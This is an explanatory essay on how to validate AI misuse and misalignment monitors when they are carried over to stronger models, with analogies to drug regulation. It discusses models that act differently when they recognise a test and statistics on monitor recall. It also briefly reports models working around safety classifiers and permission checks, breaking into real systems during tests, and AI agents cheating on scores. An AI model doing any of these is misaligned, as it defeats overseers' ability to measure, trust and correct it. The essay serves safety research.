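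Anthropic suppressed signals linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes one of these signals as representing "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing it reduced statements about being tested and increased misbehaviour. This could be because awareness of the test had been preventing misbehaviour, but it could also be because the model had become less able to notice suspicious content.

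The direction may also be wrong, since a probe meant to detect tests can instead detect multiple-choice questions. Strong steering can also damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that it made Qwen3-32B return empty answers at some settings. They also couldn't use the models' statements about being tested to show that steering had reduced test awareness, because the models rarely mentioned tests even before steering.

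A model may still behave differently in tests even when its statements about being tested disappear. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still added type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often. Because they had trained the models to behave this way, the gap in ordinary models could be quite different.

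### Handling and housing in animal research

Animals also behave differently because of the experiment. Rough handling can make a mouse more anxious in a maze, and a bare or crowded cage can change how active or aggressive it is. In a drug experiment, researchers can treat the drug and control groups alike, so that the difference between them still reflects the drug. This comparison can fail if stress changes how the drug works, but the mouse doesn't guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly.

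People may change their behaviour when they know someone is studying them. This is known as the Hawthorne effect, and *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* uses the name for similar behaviour in AI models. A control group offers less protection against this effect in models. If a developer tests a model with and without a new safeguard, and the model recognises both tests, the comparison may show little difference even if the safeguard matters in real use.

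### A monitor calibrated on a model that didn't notice

If the source model is too weak to recognise tests, awareness of being tested doesn't distort its results, so a monitor can be well calibrated for it. But that awareness may distort the results when the developer tests a target model that does recognise tests.

Suppose the source model misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 test tasks and the monitor catches 75 of them. On the target model, it catches only 45. At least three explanations fit:

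| Explanation | Unsafe tasks in tests | Recall in tests | Unsafe cases caught in tests | Unsafe tasks in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target model is safer | 60 | 75% | 45 | 60 |
| The monitor misses more | 100 | 45% | 45 | 100 |
| The target model recognises some tests | 60 | 75% | 45 | 100 |

People who read all the test transcripts can discover that the monitor is missing more bad behaviour. But they can't tell a safer model from one that recognises tests, because the transcripts could be identical. To tell them apart, the developer needs evidence from real use, or from tests that the model mistakes for real use.

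Pearl and Bareinboim's reweighting formula could in principle correct the miss rate, with the condition *z* being whether the target model recognised the test. The developer would use only the test transcripts in which it had not, since in real use the model usually does not think it is being tested. But researchers do not yet have a reliable way to identify those transcripts. Even if they did, the tasks that the model failed to recognise as tests might differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

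Probes can also fail even if the source model can't tell it is being tested. If a developer takes unsafe examples from staged tests and harmless ones from ordinary traffic, the probe may learn to detect the test format, as Devbunova's did. It would then have high recall in further staged tests but could miss the same misbehaviour in real use.

The weak source model's unsafe transcripts are still useful because the model didn't suppress its unsafe behaviour. A developer can use them to check whether a text classifier catches the kinds of misbehaviour they contain, but not to determine how often the target model will misbehave.

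## What evidence would justify using a monitor on a stronger model?

Developers often have to release a model before they have all the evidence they want about its monitors. Drug regulators face a similar problem each time a drug moves from animals to people. Their rules specify what evidence is enough for each purpose and what precautions to take when some is missing.

### Qualification for a context of use

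The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can *qualify* a test, which means concluding that drug developers may rely on it for a stated context of use. According to FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs*, the context of use sets the boundaries within which the data justify relying on the test. Any company can generally use the test within those boundaries without asking the FDA to reconsider it. Expanding the boundaries requires a new submission with more data.

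A monitor's context of use might be flagging requests for help with biological weapons in text conversations with one named model, at a stated threshold. Using the monitor on a stronger model, or on agents that run code, would widen that context and so require new data.

FDA sometimes qualifies a tool for only a very narrow context. In December 2025 it qualified its first AI-based tool, which assesses liver tissue. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the qualification covers clinical trials for one kind of fatty liver disease. The process is also slow. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* counts only eight qualified biomarkers (biological measurements such as a protein level in blood), four of them for safety. Companies can avoid the qualification process by justifying a test within a single drug application, but the next company may have to justify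 it again.

FDA is also trying to replace many animal tests. Its April 2025 roadmap set out to make them "the exception, not the norm" within three to five years, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) by NAVS, an animal-advocacy group. A year later, FDA (2026) announced that it had met its first-year goals. It had launched a database of accepted alternatives and made its pathway for qualifying new kinds of tools permanent. *FDA Releases Retrospective Report on Roadmap to Reduce Animal Testing* (Cobb, 2026) also reports the change to the pathway.

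Alternatives to animal testing, such as human cells in a dish or computer models, also stand in for a patient and need validating. FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), a draft guidance from March, calls for a context of use, relevance to human biology, a technical description of the test, and evidence that it helps with the decision at hand. Several of its detailed recommendations would suit monitors. Under the draft, developers should report sensitivity and specificity for the stated context, include reference compounds as positive and negative controls, and describe their criteria for calling a result positive, negative or inconclusive. They should also show that results stay stable across new batches of cells, just as a monitor's results would need to stay stable across model updates.

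Under the draft, the FDA will consider an unvalidated test as one part of the overall evidence if the test answers a specific question about a drug.

### The Animal Rule

The FDA normally requires human evidence that a drug works. Its *Animal Rule Summary* describes an exception, dating from 2002, for products that counter lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. Because it would be unethical to expose volunteers to these substances, the agency may rely on animal studies of effectiveness if they meet four conditions. The right-hand column lists what each condition could mean for a monitor.

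| Condition in the Animal Rule | Possible counterpart for a monitor |
|---|---|
| Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents it. | The developer understands why unsafe cases receive high scores. |
| The effect appears in more than one species expected to predict the human response, or in one sufficiently well-characterised animal model. | The monitor works on several source models trained in different ways, or on one whose results are known to predict the target's. |
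| The outcome measured in animals clearly relates to the benefit wanted in people, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness. | The developer counts missed harmful cases at the threshold actually in use, rather than reporting AUROC. |
| Data from animals and people allow researchers to choose an effective human dose. | Scores from both models allow the developer to choose a threshold for the target. |

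The rule applies only when field studies of real exposures have not been feasible and no other route to approval is open. By the same logic, a developer who can safely elicit unsafe behaviour from the target model should not rely on evidence from the source model alone. Relying on the source model alone would suit behaviour that a developer can't elicit on demand, such as a strategic lie by a model that hides its goals well.

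Even under the Animal Rule, companies must show that the product is safe in people. A monitor's main side effect is false alarms, which the developer can measure directly on harmless conversations with the target model. The FDA also attaches three requirements to approval: further studies once people use the product, where feasible and ethical; restrictions on use, if needed; and a notice to patients that the evidence of effectiveness came only from animals. A developer could similarly disclose that it had tested a monitor's recall only on weaker models.

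### First doses in people

In 2007, the year after the drug TGN1412 injured all six volunteers who received it, the European Medicines Agency issued guidance on first human trials. The revised version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), warns that a drug may not have comparable effects in animals and people, even if its target is very similar in both. Researchers therefore have to plan for effects in people that animal tests did not predict.

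Researchers begin by choosing a low dose. They may work from the highest exposure that caused no observed harm in the most relevant species, which may not be the most sensitive one. They may also work from the smallest exposure likely to have any biological effect in people, which they estimate partly from human cells. Healthy volunteers should normally receive less than the dose expected to be pharmacologically active. Researchers then usually apply a safety factor that accounts for how new the drug is and how relevant the animals are.

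Next, one volunteer receives the drug, sometimes alongside another who receives a placebo. The researchers wait and review the results before treating the rest of the group. They also review each group's results before giving the next group a higher dose, up to a maximum exposure set in advance. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction possibly caused by the drug, or if two people in the same group have severe but non-serious reactions. The researchers may not repeat a dose that triggered the rule for stopping escalation.

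A small staged release of an AI model limits the harm from a bad monitor, but it can easily end without the developer learning that the monitor is bad. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is unsafe, a trial release of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no unsafe ones. The developer therefore needs a separate test with many unsafe cases.

### Grades of evidence for monitors

The table orders the evidence for a monitor roughly by how directly it concerns the target model in real use.

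| Evidence | What it supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source and target models are alike | Trying the monitor, and deciding which differences to check | A difference that nobody checked matters |
| The monitor works on models of several sizes | Expecting it to work on similar models within that range | The next model breaks the pattern |
| The developer recorded a forecast for the next size, and it proved correct | Trusting the same forecasting method for similar models | New training or new misbehaviour makes the method unreliable |
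| The monitor catches known unsafe cases from the target model | An upper limit on the miss rate for cases of that kind | Real unsafe cases are different |
| Surveillance after release finds few failures | Continued use, with corrections | Reviewers look in the wrong place, or find the failure too late |

Similarity between two models is more useful as evidence when the developer states beforehand which similarities matter. Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 listed the conditions under which its risk assessment would also cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the report did not cover them. A developer could write similar conditions for each monitor, covering, for instance, the model's training method, output length and available tools.

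### Success at several sizes

Suppose a monitor catches all 30 unsafe cases from each of three models of increasing size. Pooling the 90 cases gives an upper limit of about 3% on the miss rate, but only if the rate is the same at every size, which is uncertain. If the true miss rates were 0.5%, 1.5% and 4.5%, tripling each time, the monitor would have a one-in-seven chance of catching all 90 cases. If the pattern continued, it would miss 13.5% of cases on the next model.

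An experiment on safety training gives some reason for optimism that methods developed on small models can carry over to larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train models out of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks. The agents developed their methods on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, the researchers then applied one of the best methods to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The larger models improved on all ten problems on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on almost all of them in conversations with an automated auditor.

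The researchers trained each larger model afresh, which is closest to refitting a monitor, so the result is not evidence about frozen monitors. They also tested ways of preventing misbehaviour rather than detecting it, and the size gap between their models was modest compared with the gap between a small research model and a leading commercial one. Still, when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, and a developer who selects a monitor on weaker models using one kind of misbehaviour may have the same problem.

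Chen and colleagues also note that benchmarks need adjusting for each model, because tasks get easier as models become more capable. An unchanged test can therefore become less informative even if the monitor still passes it.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

Refitted probes have followed fairly regular trends across model sizes, which makes forecasting possible. But a researcher who already has the target model's results can, even unintentionally, choose the formula, the data or the definition of success that makes the forecast look best. Recording the forecast before anyone tests the target model prevents this. The record should include the predicted miss rate, the threshold or the rule for setting it, the test cases, and the result that would count as a failure.

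Chen and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their experiment. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, and the software then locked the text. Another AI model checked that the agent's code matched the description.

One correct forecast is weak evidence, because a method that is right only half the time could easily produce it. That method would make five correct forecasts in a row only 3% of the time. Even after ten correct independent forecasts out of ten, the 95% lower limit on a method's success rate is only 74%. A developer who releases a few models a year would need several years to collect ten forecasts for a single monitor. Forecasting the performance of many monitors on one new model is quicker, but those forecasts are not independent, because one unexpected change in the model could make them all wrong.

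### How many unsafe cases to test

If a monitor's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of catching all of *n* independent unsafe cases is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*

The limit is about 10% with no misses in 30 cases and about 1% with none in 300. The next table shows how many cases a developer needs to establish a given limit, depending on how many the monitor misses.

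| Upper limit on the miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |

A developer should plan for some misses, because even a good monitor often fails a test that allows none. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching every case in a 300-case test.

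A developer needs about 200 unsafe cases from the weaker model and about 200 from the stronger one to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a monitor's recall from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and has a language model produce ten variations of each. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on all ten variations, the 300 cases contain no more information than 30, and the upper limit is 10% rather than 1%. Real variations are likely to fall between these extremes, so the developer should report the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of transcripts.

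Repeated attempts to pass a test also weaken the evidence. A monitor that misses 10% of cases has a 4% chance of passing a 30-case test with no misses. If a developer tries ten equally poor monitors on fresh sets of cases, the chance that at least one passes is 35%. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their AI agents' methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a monitor using one set of cases and testing it on another.

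These limits hold only for cases like those tested. If all 300 cases come from known jailbreaks, catching every one doesn't set an upper limit on the miss rate for an agent that quietly sabotages code. A developer who wants a 1% limit for each of ten kinds of misbehaviour needs about 3,000 cases. Even then, a model that recognises the tests may produce a different mix of cases in real use.

### Surveillance after release

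After release, a developer can collect unsafe cases from real use, but most of the easily found ones come from the monitor itself. The Anthropic system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. That figure includes only the cases the monitoring detected, so it doesn't measure how many it missed.

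To estimate how many unsafe conversations a monitor misses, someone has to read transcripts it did not flag. In the earlier worked example, a drop in every score left 63 unsafe conversations undetected among roughly 100,000. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of the unflagged conversations would have a 47% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 4,600. Reviewers could find misses sooner by concentrating on suspicious users or topics, but the developer would still need the random sample to estimate the overall rate.

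A search after the fact can also miss whole groups of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had used an AI agent to find the transcripts with possible internet access, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered the fourth only in August, after assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

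Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, though Claude would have missed any incident in a transcript that the scan wrongly cleared.

### How much to retest

The most cautious policy is to revalidate every monitor in full on every new model. This requires no theory of which differences between models matter, and it would catch failures that nobody predicted. It is also expensive, and it can delay the monitor as well as the model. The FDA's qualification programme shows how slow a demanding process can become. Leaving an imperfect monitor off during testing would be unhelpful, because a developer can run it without trusting it.

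Another policy is to revalidate first where failure seems most likely or most harmful. If a developer has 600 unsafe cases to divide among ten kinds of misbehaviour, it could test 60 of each. If the monitor missed none, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 5% for every kind. Testing 300 of the most worrying kind and 33 of each of the others, again with no misses, would give limits of about 1% for that kind and 9% for the others. Medical researchers have proposed something similar for biomarkers. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reports that a working group called for formal tiers of recognition, clearer ways to widen a context of use, and more systematic use of earlier evidence.

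This policy depends on predicting where monitors will fail. Duan's predictor of probe failures was only slightly better than an average of past results when applied to an unfamiliar model, which is when a developer would most need it. Chen and colleagues propose, as future research, training a forecaster on past model generations to predict which new or rare failures will appear in the next one. Until such predictions are reliable, it seems sensible to keep a minimum test for every monitor, including those that nobody expects to fail. TeGenero, for example, had no particular reason to suspect the cells that caused the TGN1412 disaster.

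A developer might also hope to avoid much of the retesting by using a monitor that adapts to each new model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. A short added instruction tells Claude to judge whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation. The researchers argue that assessments improve as models do, because the model that had the conversation also judges it.

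On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI judge had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. This is good evidence that it improves on the existing monitors when used alongside them.

The 78% measures agreement with another monitor, so it is not recall in the usual sense. Suppose there are 100 unsafe conversations and the stronger judge correctly flags 80 of them. Self-assessment would flag about 62 of those 80. Its true recall could be from 62%, if it missed all of the other 20, to 82%, if it caught them all. If a new model and the judge miss more of the same unsafe conversations, their agreement could rise while recall falls.

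Self-assessment also relies on the model to report honestly. That assumption is reasonable when a user is trying to misuse the model, though a jailbreak that gets the model to help might also get it to call the conversation safe. It is much less reasonable if the model itself is hiding something. A developer doesn't have to rebuild a portable monitor for each model, but still has to check that it works on each one.

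### What developers report

In practice, companies mix these policies. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the biology safeguards from Fable 5 but updated the cyberattack safeguards and widened their safety margin because the model was more capable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes refitted probes alongside updated versions of older text classifiers. Google DeepMind's study of its Gemini probes did not include a test on a new model.

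Anthropic also applied something like a stopping rule after the cybersecurity incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier for them. It designed the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed paused until people could review them, and others until the classifier was updated.

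Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes evaluations of the monitors that check internal use. Part of its safety case is that experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This inference relies on the new models being similar to the earlier ones, and the report combines it with direct assessments of the new models. It also acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

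Even a well-tested monitor can't catch unsafe conversations it doesn't run on. The same report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a monitor has 99% recall but 5% of unsafe conversations bypass it, the system catches about 94% of them.

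Outsiders can check little of this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the report itself. Reviewers with only a report can find weak arguments, but they can't look for unsafe transcripts that the monitors missed. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future, after Anthropic announced changes to its work with independent evaluators.

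GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examined what companies disclose about reviewing their own agents' transcripts after the fact, and found disclosures only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many reach a human reviewer after later filters discard some alarms. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
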